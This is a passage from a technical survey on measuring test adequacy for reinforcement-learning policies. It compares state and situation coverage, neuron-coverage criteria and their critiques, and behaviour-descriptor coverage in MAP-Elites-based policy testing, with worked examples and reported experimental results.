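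The evidence for these criteria comes mostly from outside reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues tested theirs on a speech-to-text system by altering recordings in eight ways, such as changing the volume or adding background noise, and counted a test as failing if the transcription changed a lot. They report that finer grids were better at distinguishing recordings, and that generating tests for higher coverage helped find defects. *DeepCover* (2024) later compared its abstract states with DeepStellar's on handwritten digits and spoken commands, and found that the usefulness of each criterion varied with the network and the data. These results may not carry over to agents, because a policy's actions determine what it observes next, while a speech-to-text system's output has no effect on the recording.

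For policies, a tester can instead learn a simplified model of the task itself. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, for example, selects test cases from a Markov decision process that a model-learning algorithm produced. A learned model gives the tester an explicit list of states and transitions to cover, but the list leaves out any that the model lacks.

### Covering situations rather than states

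All the criteria so far start from numbers that the simulator or network stores. In *Situation Coverage*, a proposal for testing autonomous robots, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) instead suggested measuring the share of possible situations that the tests have put the robot in. A situation is something an engineer can describe, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van while the robot is turning left.

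A tester chooses the features that make up a situation and lists the values each can take. For example, four road layouts, five kinds of other road user and three types of weather make 60 combinations. The tester can write this list before the policy exists and keep it when the policy changes. The tester can also report gaps in terms an engineer can act on, such as "no tests with a cyclist at a roundabout in fog" rather than "cell 7,314 is empty".

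This method depends on people choosing the right features. If nobody thought to include low sun, a suite can cover all 60 situations without ever testing it. Each combination also includes many different cases, since a cyclist at a roundabout could be at any distance and any speed. As with the grid, the number of combinations multiplies with each feature added.

PhysCov, which Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023) developed for autonomous vehicles, derives its situations from sensor readings instead of a written list. It works out where the vehicle could physically go in the near future, given its speed and steering, then uses a simplified geometric shape to describe what the sensors detect inside that region. Two moments with the same description count as the same situation. If a car is driving forwards at speed, a wall just ahead affects the description but a wall behind does not. Reachability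 is therefore part of how each situation is defined, whereas with grid criteria the tester has to decide separately which cells belong in the denominator. The result also depends on how finely the tester describes the shape.

According to Guo and colleagues, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) use test outcomes to identify the features of a driving scenario that most influence safety, then use those features to place each scenario on a two-dimensional map. The method then measures the area that the test scenarios span, the area that contains the failures, and the ratio of the tested area to the whole scenario region. Measuring the failure area helps because 50 failures in one small patch suggest fewer separate faults than 50 spread across the map. However, because the features are chosen from observed outcomes, there is no basis for including a feature that causes failures only in scenarios nobody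 has run.

Coverage is simpler to measure in video games, because the designers have already listed everything in the level. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025) used the game Lab Recruits, whose levels contain buttons and doors. Entity coverage is the percentage of object conditions that the agent has observed or brought about, such as a door being open or a button being pressed. A level with three buttons and two doors has ten such conditions, two for each object. Entity connection coverage is the percentage of links between objects that the agent has exercised. The study also plots where the agent went as a heat map. The two percentages can capture things that a map of positions would miss, since an agent could walk over every part of the first room without opening the door to the next. In this study the agent tests the game, but someone testing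 a policy could count the same items.

### Order, timing and history

A grid does not record when the agent entered a cell or what it had done before. This matters less if the policy has no memory and observes the full state of a Markov decision process. Two cars with exactly the same position and velocity then have the same probabilities of future outcomes, however they got there.

Two cars in the same cell are rarely in the same state. One might be moving slightly faster and make it over the hill while the other rolls back. How a car entered the cell affects where in the cell it is, so a tester who has seen one car pass through can't assume the next will behave the same way. Transition coverage gives a little information about how the car entered, because it records the previous cell.

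The grid also omits the number of steps left, which matters when episodes have a time limit. The tester can add it as a third variable, but even ten broad bands of time turn 400 cells into 4,000. The oracle may also depend on the whole trajectory. If a delivery robot has to collect a parcel before going to the customer, visiting the two places in the wrong order is a failure, but state coverage based on location is the same for either order.

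History matters most when the policy has a memory. A recurrent policy can act differently in the same environment state if its hidden state has changed. Covering only the environment's states therefore leaves much of the policy's behaviour untested, so the tester also has to cover hidden states and their combinations with environment states.

Counting whole sequences would capture order, but the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable. If each MountainCar cell leads to at most nine cells, there are up to 23.6 million sequences of five moves. *AgentAssay* includes a limited amount of history in each state through a fingerprint of the recent conversation. If this approach were applied literally, almost every conversation would count as new, so the result depends on which histories the tester groups together. There is no agreed way to group them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*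 (2026) found no widely accepted adequacy standard for testing such agents, and suggests execution trajectories and memory states as examples of what future criteria could cover.

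## Does neuron coverage show that a policy has been well tested?

Neuron coverage counts the neurons in a policy's network that became active during testing, whereas state coverage counts the situations the policy met. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function to the total before passing the result to the next layer. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

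Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with *DeepXplore*, a tool that ran several networks on the same inputs and looked for disagreements between them. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

For a policy, the test inputs are the observations at every step of every episode, so one 200-step run of MountainCar supplies 200 of them. Neuron coverage seems to avoid the worst problem with grids. A network with 500 neurons has 500 items to cover whether the policy observes two numbers or two thousand, and the tester doesn't have to divide up the state space. However, the tester needs access to the network's internals, which an outside supplier may not give.

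### Why activating every neuron might matter

The argument for neuron coverage copies the one for statement coverage:

1. A network runs the same code for every input, so any difference between two decisions must come from its neurons' outputs.
2. Each neuron does a separate job, much as a statement does in a program.
3. If a neuron does its job badly, the fault can't show until a test activates that neuron.
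4. Inputs that activate the same neurons pass or fail together, so a tester doesn't need to try many of them.

If all of this is true, a test suite with higher coverage checks more of what the policy can do, and one with full coverage leaves little unchecked.

Nobody disputes that the differences lie in the neurons' outputs, but the idea that each neuron does a separate job is much weaker. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, point out that the neurons in a layer process an input jointly, and that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result. Such a neuron is therefore different from a program statement that never runs, which can't affect the result.

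In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) reject the idea that similar inputs pass or fail together, because adversarial examples exist. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the change makes the network give a wrong answer.

A network with four neurons is enough to show how the argument fails. Suppose a policy observes a single number, x, and pushes either right or left. Its hidden neurons, the ones between the input and the output, are

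h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

h₃ = max(0, x − 1)

h₄ = max(0, −x − 1)

and its output is

output = 0.5 − h₁ + 3h₃ + h₂ + h₄

The policy pushes right if the output is positive, and pushing right is always correct. The table shows four single decisions.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Pass |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | Pass |
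| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Fail |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | Fail |

A tester who tries only x = 2 and x = −2 sees both tests pass. With the threshold at zero, they activate all four neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. But the policy fails whenever x is between 0.5 and 1.25. From 0 to 1, the output is 0.5 − x, which is negative once x passes 0.5. Above 1, h₃ becomes active and the output is 2x − 2.5, which stays negative until x reaches 1.25. If x is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, the policy makes the wrong decision almost a fifth of the time.

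The inputs 1.1 and 2 activate the same neurons, but the policy fails at 1.1 and passes at 2. The outcome depends on how strongly each neuron responds, because h₁ lowers the output and h₃ raises it. Tests that cover every combination of active neurons can still miss the failure. Only five combinations can occur in this network (including the one with no active neurons, at x = 0), and tests at 2, 0.3, 0, −0.5 and −2 produce all five and pass.

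### Finer ways of counting

In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with several more detailed criteria. Most of them start by running the training data through the network and recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron. With N for the number of neurons, the main formulas, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) give them in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, come to this:

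k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test input reaches) ÷ (k × N), where each neuron's training range has k equal sections

boundary coverage = (neurons that go above their training range + neurons that go below it) ÷ (2 × N)

top-k coverage = (neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test input) ÷ N

Strong activation coverage is a variant of boundary coverage that counts only the neurons that go above their range, and divides by N.

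If the four-neuron policy saw every x from −2 to 2 in training, its two passing tests score as follows:

| Criterion | Items to cover | Coverage from x = 2 and x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Multisection, 2 sections per neuron | 8 | 100% |
| Multisection, 4 sections per neuron | 16 | 50% |
| Boundary | 8 | 0% |
| Strong activation | 4 | 0% |
| Top-1 | 4 | 50% |
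| Top-2 | 4 | 100% |

Of the criteria here, only the multisection criterion with four sections guarantees that a suite with full coverage finds the fault. To cover the second section of h₁, which runs from 0.5 to 1, the tester must choose an x in the same range, and every such x causes a failure. But a suite can cover the other 15 sections, or 94% of the total, without a failure, so a team with a 90% threshold could stop there and miss the fault.

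Dividing h₁ into sections works so well because h₁ equals x whenever x is positive, which makes the sections a grid on the state space. In a realistic policy, each neuron's output combines many state variables, so very different states can fall in the same section.

The other criteria do worse. Tests at x = 3 and x = −3 both pass and bring strong activation coverage to 100%. Boundary coverage can't rise above 50%, because a ReLU neuron never goes below zero. Top-1 coverage can't rise above 50% here either, because h₃ is smaller than h₁ whenever it is active. The items that no test can cover are like dead code, and in a large network the tester has no easy way to identify them.

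Top-1 coverage of the output layer is the same as action coverage if the network has one output for each action and the policy takes the action with the highest output.

Surprise coverage works with the whole pattern of neuron outputs instead of individual neurons. The tester measures how far the pattern for a new input is from the patterns that training inputs produced. This distance is the input's surprise. The tester then chooses a maximum value U and divides the range from zero to U into m equal buckets:

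surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one test input) ÷ m

A high score requires a mixture of familiar, slightly unusual and very unusual inputs, but two inputs can be equally surprising for unrelated reasons. In MountainCar, a very fast car and a car near the left wall might be equally surprising, and testing either one would fill the bucket for both. The score also depends on the maximum, U, because raising it adds buckets that may be impossible to fill. Some versions are also slow. One compares each new input with every training input. Yuan and colleagues found that it took more than 12 hours on a single test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while faster criteria took a few minutes.

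### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers developed these criteria for networks that label images, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on those networks. An image classifier handles each input separately, so the experiments don't cover long sequences of decisions, but they do test whether neuron activation is closely related to faults.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added neuron coverage to projected gradient descent (PGD), an existing method for producing adversarial examples. PGD calculates from the network itself which small changes to an image will make a wrong answer more likely, and the added term also favoured activating more neurons. According to Yang and colleagues, this made the method worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that in the 2020 study higher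 coverage could come with less natural images, and sometimes with fewer detected faults. These results are mainly a reason not to make neuron coverage a target, since a measure can describe ordinary test suites fairly and still become misleading once a program starts maximising it.

Yan and colleagues, also in 2020, studied whether raising coverage improves a network. They altered training images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept the altered images that the network misclassified and that also raised coverage. They added these to the training data in batches and retrained the network after each one. Coverage rose from batch to batch, but the quality of the retrained networks didn't rise with it. They measured quality mostly by resistance to adversarial examples.

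Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network and a fourth dataset. They also retrained networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and, separately, on misclassified images that didn't. If coverage identifies valuable tests, the images that raised it should have helped more. On 11 measures of quality, they found no statistically significant difference. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no real effect. Theirs were between 0.079 and 0.487, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

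This doesn't prove that coverage makes no difference, since several of the p-values were fairly low and a larger experiment might have found a small effect. Also, every image in both groups had already made the network fail, so the experiment shows which failures make good training data but not whether coverage helps to find failures.

Yan and colleagues had also found PGD better at exposing failures than DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random, guided by coverage. The replication confirmed this (p < 0.001). The result is unsurprising because PGD, unlike DeepHunter, aims directly at errors. A fairer test of coverage would compare DeepHunter's alterations with and without coverage as a guide.

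One finding is more favourable to DeepHunter. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on examples from PGD and a similar method, accuracy on DeepHunter's tests fell. So DeepHunter found failures that the more productive methods didn't help to fix. They suspected the cause was alterations such as rotation, which PGD can't perform, but a version of DeepHunter without those alterations gave much the same result.

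Aghababaeyan and colleagues came closest to answering the question a tester would ask. They compared suites of equal size, to separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of tests, and they counted faults instead of failures. To estimate the number of faults, they clustered misclassified images by their visual features, their correct label and the label the network predicted, and counted each cluster as one fault. This gave between 85 and 187 faults, depending on the network and the dataset.

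To check the clusters, they retrained the network on 85% of the images in each of the ten largest clusters in two networks, one cluster at a time, and tested it on the rest. The network had originally got all of these images wrong. After retraining, it got about two-thirds of the held-out images right, but less than a third of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore approximate separate faults reasonably well, though there is clearly some overlap.

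For each network, they then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated each suite's coverage with the number of faults it detected. They did the same for geometric diversity, which does not depend on the tested network. It uses a separate network to describe each image as a list of features and measures how widely those lists are spread. The table shows the lowest and highest correlation across the five sizes.

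| Network and images | Neuron coverage | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | −0.22 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | −0.07 to 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits (MNIST) | −0.06 to 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| LeNet-4, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | −0.06 to 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.32 |

Only two of these 20 correlations for neuron coverage were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The more elaborate criteria were also erratic. For LeNet-1, boundary coverage correlated with faults at −0.30 in suites of 100 images and at 0.32 in suites of 200, both significant. A tester who used it to choose between suites would therefore do worse than chance with 100 images and better than chance with 200.

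With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues could easily have missed a weak relationship between coverage and faults. Their conclusion that the two aren't correlated is therefore a little too strong, though a relationship that weak would be of little use to a tester.

Geometric diversity did better, but even its best correlation, 0.39, leaves about 85% of the variation in the suites' ranking unexplained. It may also have had an advantage, because the clusters that stand for faults come from the same image features that geometric diversity uses. A suite with a wide spread of features may therefore touch more clusters almost automatically. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering the whole test set, including the images the network got right, and found no positive relationship between the number of clusters a suite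 touched and the number of faults it detected. This makes such an advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Neural coverage and its critics

Yuan and colleagues accept that the older criteria are poor. They think this is because thresholds and sections discard most of the information in a neuron's output, and because counting neurons separately ignores how they vary together. Their own criterion, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely each layer's outputs spread out over the test inputs.

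The calculation uses covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a standard measure of spread. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (1 ÷ m²) × (sum of |covariance of neuron i and neuron j| over all pairs i, j)

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. It needs no threshold or number of sections. The settings of the older criteria can matter a great deal. In one test, with a network that generates images, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 was 99.97% for a varied set of 32,000 inputs, and still 99.95% for a set restricted to a tenth of the image categories.

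Yuan and colleagues compared criteria using test sets that they expected any good criterion to rank in a particular order. One set contained 10,000 real photographs. They made two others by adding slight random noise to thousands of copies of just 100 of those photographs. The table shows how much coverage of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, each set added beyond the training data.

| Test set | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | NLC |
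|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real photographs | 2.15 points | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 2.52 points | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 4.54 points | 0.47 |

The real photographs ranked last by neuron coverage but first, by a wide margin, by NLC. NLC rose by about 1.0 for the real photographs and by 8.6 for adversarial versions of photographs from the same test set. Neuron coverage rose less for the adversarial versions (0.41 points) than for the real photographs (2.15 points).

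Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide a search. They started with 1,000 images, altered them repeatedly for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours, and kept the alterations that raised coverage. On ResNet-50, the search with NLC triggered more errors than random alteration or a search with any of the older criteria, on both datasets. Each error is a misclassified image, so the comparison counts failures, although Yuan and colleagues also report that the errors were more varied.

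Kim and colleagues object first that NLC isn't really a coverage criterion, because running another test can lower it. In their example, two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did and more.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and updated the score only when it increased, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 10.42%, depending on the network and dataset.

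The four-neuron policy shows how this could affect the search for a fault. The figures here count the output as a separate layer. The passing tests at x = 2 and x = −2 give an NLC of 1.56. Adding the failing test at x = 1 raises the score to 3.06, so a search guided by NLC would keep that input and try variations of it. But suppose the search tries x = −10 first. That test passes and raises the score to about 70. Adding x = 1 then lowers it to 67, so the search would discard the one input that leads to the fault.

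NLC also has no upper limit, because a more extreme input can always raise the score. No value corresponds to complete coverage, so Kim and colleagues see no way to use NLC as a stopping criterion. Yuan and colleagues had suggested that developers make the score as large as possible, but a team following this advice still wouldn't know when it had tested enough.

Another complaint about NLC is that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every network that Kim and colleagues tested. The score therefore mainly measures how much the network's final outputs vary, and the earlier layers, which were supposed to reveal the network's inner workings, hardly affect it.

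They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the outputs occupy, but accept that it would share the more basic problems. It would also be zero whenever a suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, or whenever even one neuron's output never changes, which is common in ReLU networks.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the orderings that Yuan and colleagues used to compare criteria. For one ordering, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 ordinary images must have higher coverage than a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classified correctly, because the perturbed images revealed no errors. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of image on 101 mutants with planted faults. The ordinary images killed 44 and the perturbed ones killed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the perturbed images were clearly worse, though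 a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they were better.

Kim and colleagues describe the experiment on guiding a search as properly designed, and they agree that NLC could be useful for generating tests. They reject the claim that NLC measures how good a finished suite is, and their objections on that point are convincing. NLC's score depends on the order of the tests and has no maximum, so it can't support a threshold or an assurance claim. The comparisons with real and copied photographs still show that repetition inflates NLC less easily than it inflates neuron coverage, but nobody in this exchange tested NLC on a policy.

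### Evidence from policies

*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) studied two networks that learn MountainCar. Both use the DQN algorithm, in which the network estimates how much future reward each action will bring and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward was 10 for reaching the flag and −1 for any other step. Each network trained in five stages of 1,000 episodes, and the researchers ran 20 test episodes after every training episode that reached the flag.

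| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 4 | 2 |
| Average cumulative neuron coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Fall in that coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Test episodes that reached the flag | 42% of 37,260 | 77% of 74,240 |
| Correlation between neuron coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Same correlation, layer by layer | −0.36 to 0.02 | −0.62 to −0.12 |

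Network A had higher coverage in training than network B but a lower success rate in testing. Coverage was almost uncorrelated with reward in network A, while in network B more neurons tended to be active when the reward was lower. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that good neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task, and they call the study preliminary.

This is a reasonable conclusion about success, but a tester wants to know about faults. In this version of MountainCar, a low reward mostly means that the car took a long time to reach the goal or never did. If anything, the correlation of −0.56 suggests that network B activated more neurons during bad episodes. Tests with high coverage would then be more likely to fail, which might make coverage useful for finding failures.

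The study can't really support that reading either. The coverage figure in these correlations is the share of neurons active at a given moment in an episode, not the share activated by a whole test suite. The study also didn't compare test suites to see which found more faults. Reward is a poor substitute for counting faults, because a policy that fails only in a narrow range of situations could still earn a high average reward.

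An active neuron also means something different in the last layer of these networks. Each of the layer's three neurons estimates the future reward for one action, so its output exceeds a threshold when that estimate is high enough. Activation is therefore a poor guide to which action the policy will take, because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not it exceeds the threshold.

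The fall in coverage between training and testing may be the most useful result for a tester, but it has several possible explanations. The test episodes may have been too similar to each other, leaving large parts of the network idle. The idle neurons may instead respond to states that the car reached only during training, when the algorithm takes random actions to explore, and that the trained policy never enters. Some neurons may also have become permanently inactive as the network changed during training. The tester knows how many neurons the network has but not how many this policy can activate from its permitted starts, so neuron coverage has the same problem with its denominator as state coverage.

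The study tested only two networks, on one task and with one training algorithm, so we can't tell why the correlations were so different. The networks had different structures and different inputs (network A received the previous state as well as the current one), and either could be the reason. Later work sometimes overstates the result. Yang and colleagues, for instance, cite it as showing that neuron coverage is ineffective for testing deep reinforcement learning.

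*Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) compared tests chosen from a learned Markov model on their efficiency and on how they activated the policy's neurons. This comparison can show that one way of choosing tests activates more of the network than another, but not that activating more is worthwhile, because it uses neuron activation as one of its measures of the tests.

Neither study shows whether policy test suites with higher neuron coverage detect more faults than others with the same budget, a question Aghababaeyan and colleagues asked about classifiers. The case against neuron coverage for policies therefore rests largely on the classifier results and on examples like the four-neuron network. These are good reasons not to trust a high coverage figure, but they do not show how well neuron coverage works on policies.

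The classifier results may not carry over exactly to whole episodes. Suppose the four-neuron policy has to reach x = 3, and each decision moves it 0.4 to the right or left. From x = −2, it moves right until it gets to 0.8. The output there is negative, so it moves back to 0.4, and it alternates between the two positions until time runs out. This single episode exposes the fault that the two separate decisions missed, but it reaches only 75% neuron coverage because the policy never gets far enough to activate h₃.

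## How is coverage measured with behaviour descriptors?

The four-neuron policy that got stuck between 0.4 and 0.8 reverses direction at every step once it gets there. Neuron coverage doesn't record this, but a behaviour descriptor, such as the number of reversals in each episode, would show it immediately.

More exactly, a behaviour descriptor is a function that takes a trajectory τ and returns a short list of numbers:

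b(τ) = (b₁, b₂, …, b_d)

For a two-legged robot, the list might be the share of time that each foot touches the ground:

b₁ = (steps with the left foot on the ground) ÷ (steps in the episode)

b₂ = (steps with the right foot on the ground) ÷ (steps in the episode)

A robot that walks normally might score (0.6, 0.6), and one that hops on its left foot might score (0.5, 0). The tester divides the range of each number into intervals, as with the state grid, and counts the cells that contain at least one episode. An episode of 200 steps can visit dozens of state cells but gives only one descriptor, so 500 episodes can fill at most 500 descriptor cells.

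Descriptors can capture features of a whole episode that no single state contains, such as how many times a car swung back and forth. They also discard a lot of information. For example, a robot that hops on its left foot for half the episode and its right foot for the other half has the same averages as one that steps from foot to foot throughout.

### MAP-Elites and its archive

Behaviour descriptors come from quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from each other. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. In one experiment they used it to design soft robots out of small blocks. The quality of a design was the distance it moved in ten simulated seconds, and its two descriptors were the share of stiff "bone" blocks and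 the share of the available space that the robot filled. The algorithm works like this:

1. The user chooses a quality measure and the descriptors, then divides the descriptor space into cells.
2. The program generates some random solutions and runs each one to find its quality and descriptor.
3. It places each solution in the matching cell. If several solutions belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
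4. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the solution there and makes a small random change to the copy.
5. It runs the changed copy and stores it if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

The stored solutions are called elites, and together they form the archive. Mouret and Clune suggest that MAP-Elites fills more cells than random sampling because random solutions may nearly all land in the middle of the map, while a small change to a solution near the edge often produces another near the edge. In their experiments with soft robots and small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled significantly more cells than the alternatives, though they describe the data as preliminary.

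Suppose the solutions are control programs for the two-legged robot, and quality is the number of metres it walks in ten seconds. The invented archive below divides the fraction of time each foot touches the ground into three equal ranges.

| | Right foot: 0 to ⅓ | Right foot: ⅓ to ⅔ | Right foot: ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot: 0 to ⅓ | empty | 4 | empty |
| Left foot: ⅓ to ⅔ | 5 | 9 | 6 |
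| Left foot: ⅔ to 1 | empty | 7 | 2 |

Researchers usually report two figures for an archive:

archive coverage = (filled cells) ÷ (all cells)

QD-score = sum of the qualities of all the elites

Here archive coverage is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, and the QD-score is 33. The next three programs in the search change these figures in different ways.

| New program (left, right) | Metres | Effect on the archive | Coverage | QD-score |
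|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 8 | None, because the cell already holds a 9 | 67% | 33 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 3 | Fills an empty cell | 78% | 36 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 6 | Replaces the 2 | 78% | 40 |

The QD-score, which *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) credits to Pugh and colleagues, mixes variety with quality. Ten poor solutions can score as much as two good ones, so it is best to report coverage separately. The score also misbehaves when qualities are negative. If quality were the MountainCar reward, which is −1 per step, filling an empty cell with a 120-step run would lower the score by 120. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by rescaling:

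QD-score = sum over elites of (quality − lowest quality) ÷ (highest quality − lowest quality)

"Coverage" also has several meanings in this literature. The 2022 benchmark counts filled cells. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) divides that count by the total number of cells. Mouret and Clune divide it by the number of cells that any solution could fill. Nobody knows that number for their tasks, so they use the number of cells that at least one run of any method filled. If one run fills 60 cells and all the runs together fill 80, the run scores 75%. Adding a method that fills 20 cells no earlier run had filled would lower the same run's score to 60%.

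### Varying the policy or varying the test

Roboticists mostly use MAP-Elites to search over policies. The program keeps the task fixed and varies the policy, producing an archive of policies that each behave differently. A robot with a damaged leg can then try other ways of walking from the archive. High coverage here means that the search found many kinds of policy, but it does not measure faults in any one of them.

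For testing, the policy has to stay fixed while the program varies the start state or the environment. The archive then holds test cases, and its coverage measures how many kinds of behaviour those tests produced in that one policy. The two archives are easy to confuse because they can use the same descriptors and grid.

| | Building a collection of policies | Testing one policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The policy | The start state or environment |
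| What each cell keeps | The best policy that behaves this way | The test on which the policy behaves this way and does worst |
| What an empty cell may mean | No policy can behave this way, or the search missed it | This policy never behaves this way, or the tests missed it |

*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) searches for environments that make an agent behave in many different ways, and uses a neural network to predict the agent's behaviour so that the search needs fewer full simulations. It also notes that behaviour varies between agents, so an archive built for one policy may not have the same coverage for another. Betten and colleagues build test suites to reuse across policies. They divide a general test case descriptor into cells to keep the suites varied, and check which policies fail on the resulting tests. If a policy takes a skill or an instruction as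 an input, the test case has to include that too.

A tester can measure descriptor coverage for any test suite with recorded trajectories, even if MAP-Elites didn't generate the tests. The study of human-robot scenarios computed descriptors for tests from other search methods and afterwards placed the tests in an empty archive.

### Testing policies with a quality-diversity search

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) present the first version of policy testing as a quality-diversity search. Each solution is a test case, its descriptor summarises what the policy did, and the search favours tests in which the policy earns low reward. They fixed all the randomness in the simulator, so each test produced one trajectory and one descriptor. They tested one trained policy in each of three environments.

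| Environment | What a test sets | Descriptors | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The initial force on the spacecraft (two numbers) | Horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground | It crashes or leaves the screen |
| Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground | 15 sections of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | Average position relative to the goal and average body angle | Its body hits the ground |
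| Taxi, on an 18 × 13 map | Where the taxi and passenger start, and the destination | Actions taken to pick up the passenger, and then to drop them off | An illegal action or a collision |

Mazouni and colleagues compared four ways of generating tests. Two were quality-diversity methods: MAP-Elites and Novelty Search, which looks for unfamiliar behaviour and ignores reward. The others were random testing and MDPFuzz, which favours tests that lead to improbable sequences of states. The researchers ran 5,000 tests with each method and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured coverage on a grid of 50 × 50 cells.

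They count every failing test case as a separate fault. The table compares each method with random testing.

| | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests, Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Failing tests, Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Failing tests, Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |
| Cells with a failing test, Lunar Lander | +189% | +138% | no significant difference |
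| Cells with a failing test, other two environments | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing in all three environments. It also filled 7% to 14% more cells than random testing, counting both passing and failing tests.

The evidence that MAP-Elites and Novelty Search find more varied failures than random testing is weaker than the evidence that they find more failures. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about three times as many failing tests as random testing, in just under three times as many cells, so the number of failing tests per cell barely changed. The same is true of Novelty Search. The extra variety may come from having more failures. In Bipedal Walker, both methods found many more failing tests without reaching significantly more cells, so most of the extra failures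 resembled ones that random testing also found.

Mazouni and colleagues also measured variety without using the descriptors. For each episode, they averaged the distance from its final state to the three nearest final states from other episodes. Among the Lunar Lander failures, this average was up to 30% lower for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing, even though those methods reached far more cells. The researchers attribute this to the descriptors, which record only the first contact with the ground. The spacecraft may touch down in many different places, then slide and crash into the same edge of the landscape.

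This may be right, but the average distance also tends to shrink when there are more failures. If failures are spread evenly over a two-dimensional area, tripling their number reduces the distance between neighbours by about 42%. The 30% drop could therefore come partly or entirely from the larger number of failures. Comparing equal-sized random samples of failures from each method would remove this effect.

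The researchers tried four pairs of descriptors on Bipedal Walker to see how much the choice mattered. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failing tests than random testing, depending on the pair, while Novelty Search ranged from about 20% fewer to 90% more. They attribute MAP-Elites' narrower range to its reliance on reward, which doesn't depend on the descriptors. A tester who has to choose descriptors before seeing any results would therefore take a bigger risk with Novelty Search.

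Using low reward as a substitute for failure can make the search discard real failures. Suppose a MountainCar oracle treats hitting the left wall as a failure and ends the episode. A run that hits the wall after 40 steps earns −40, while a slow but successful run might earn −180. If both have the same descriptor, MAP-Elites keeps the successful run because its reward is lower, and discards the failure. Testers should therefore save every failing test separately. Mazouni and colleagues counted a cell as faulty if at least one failing test fell in it.

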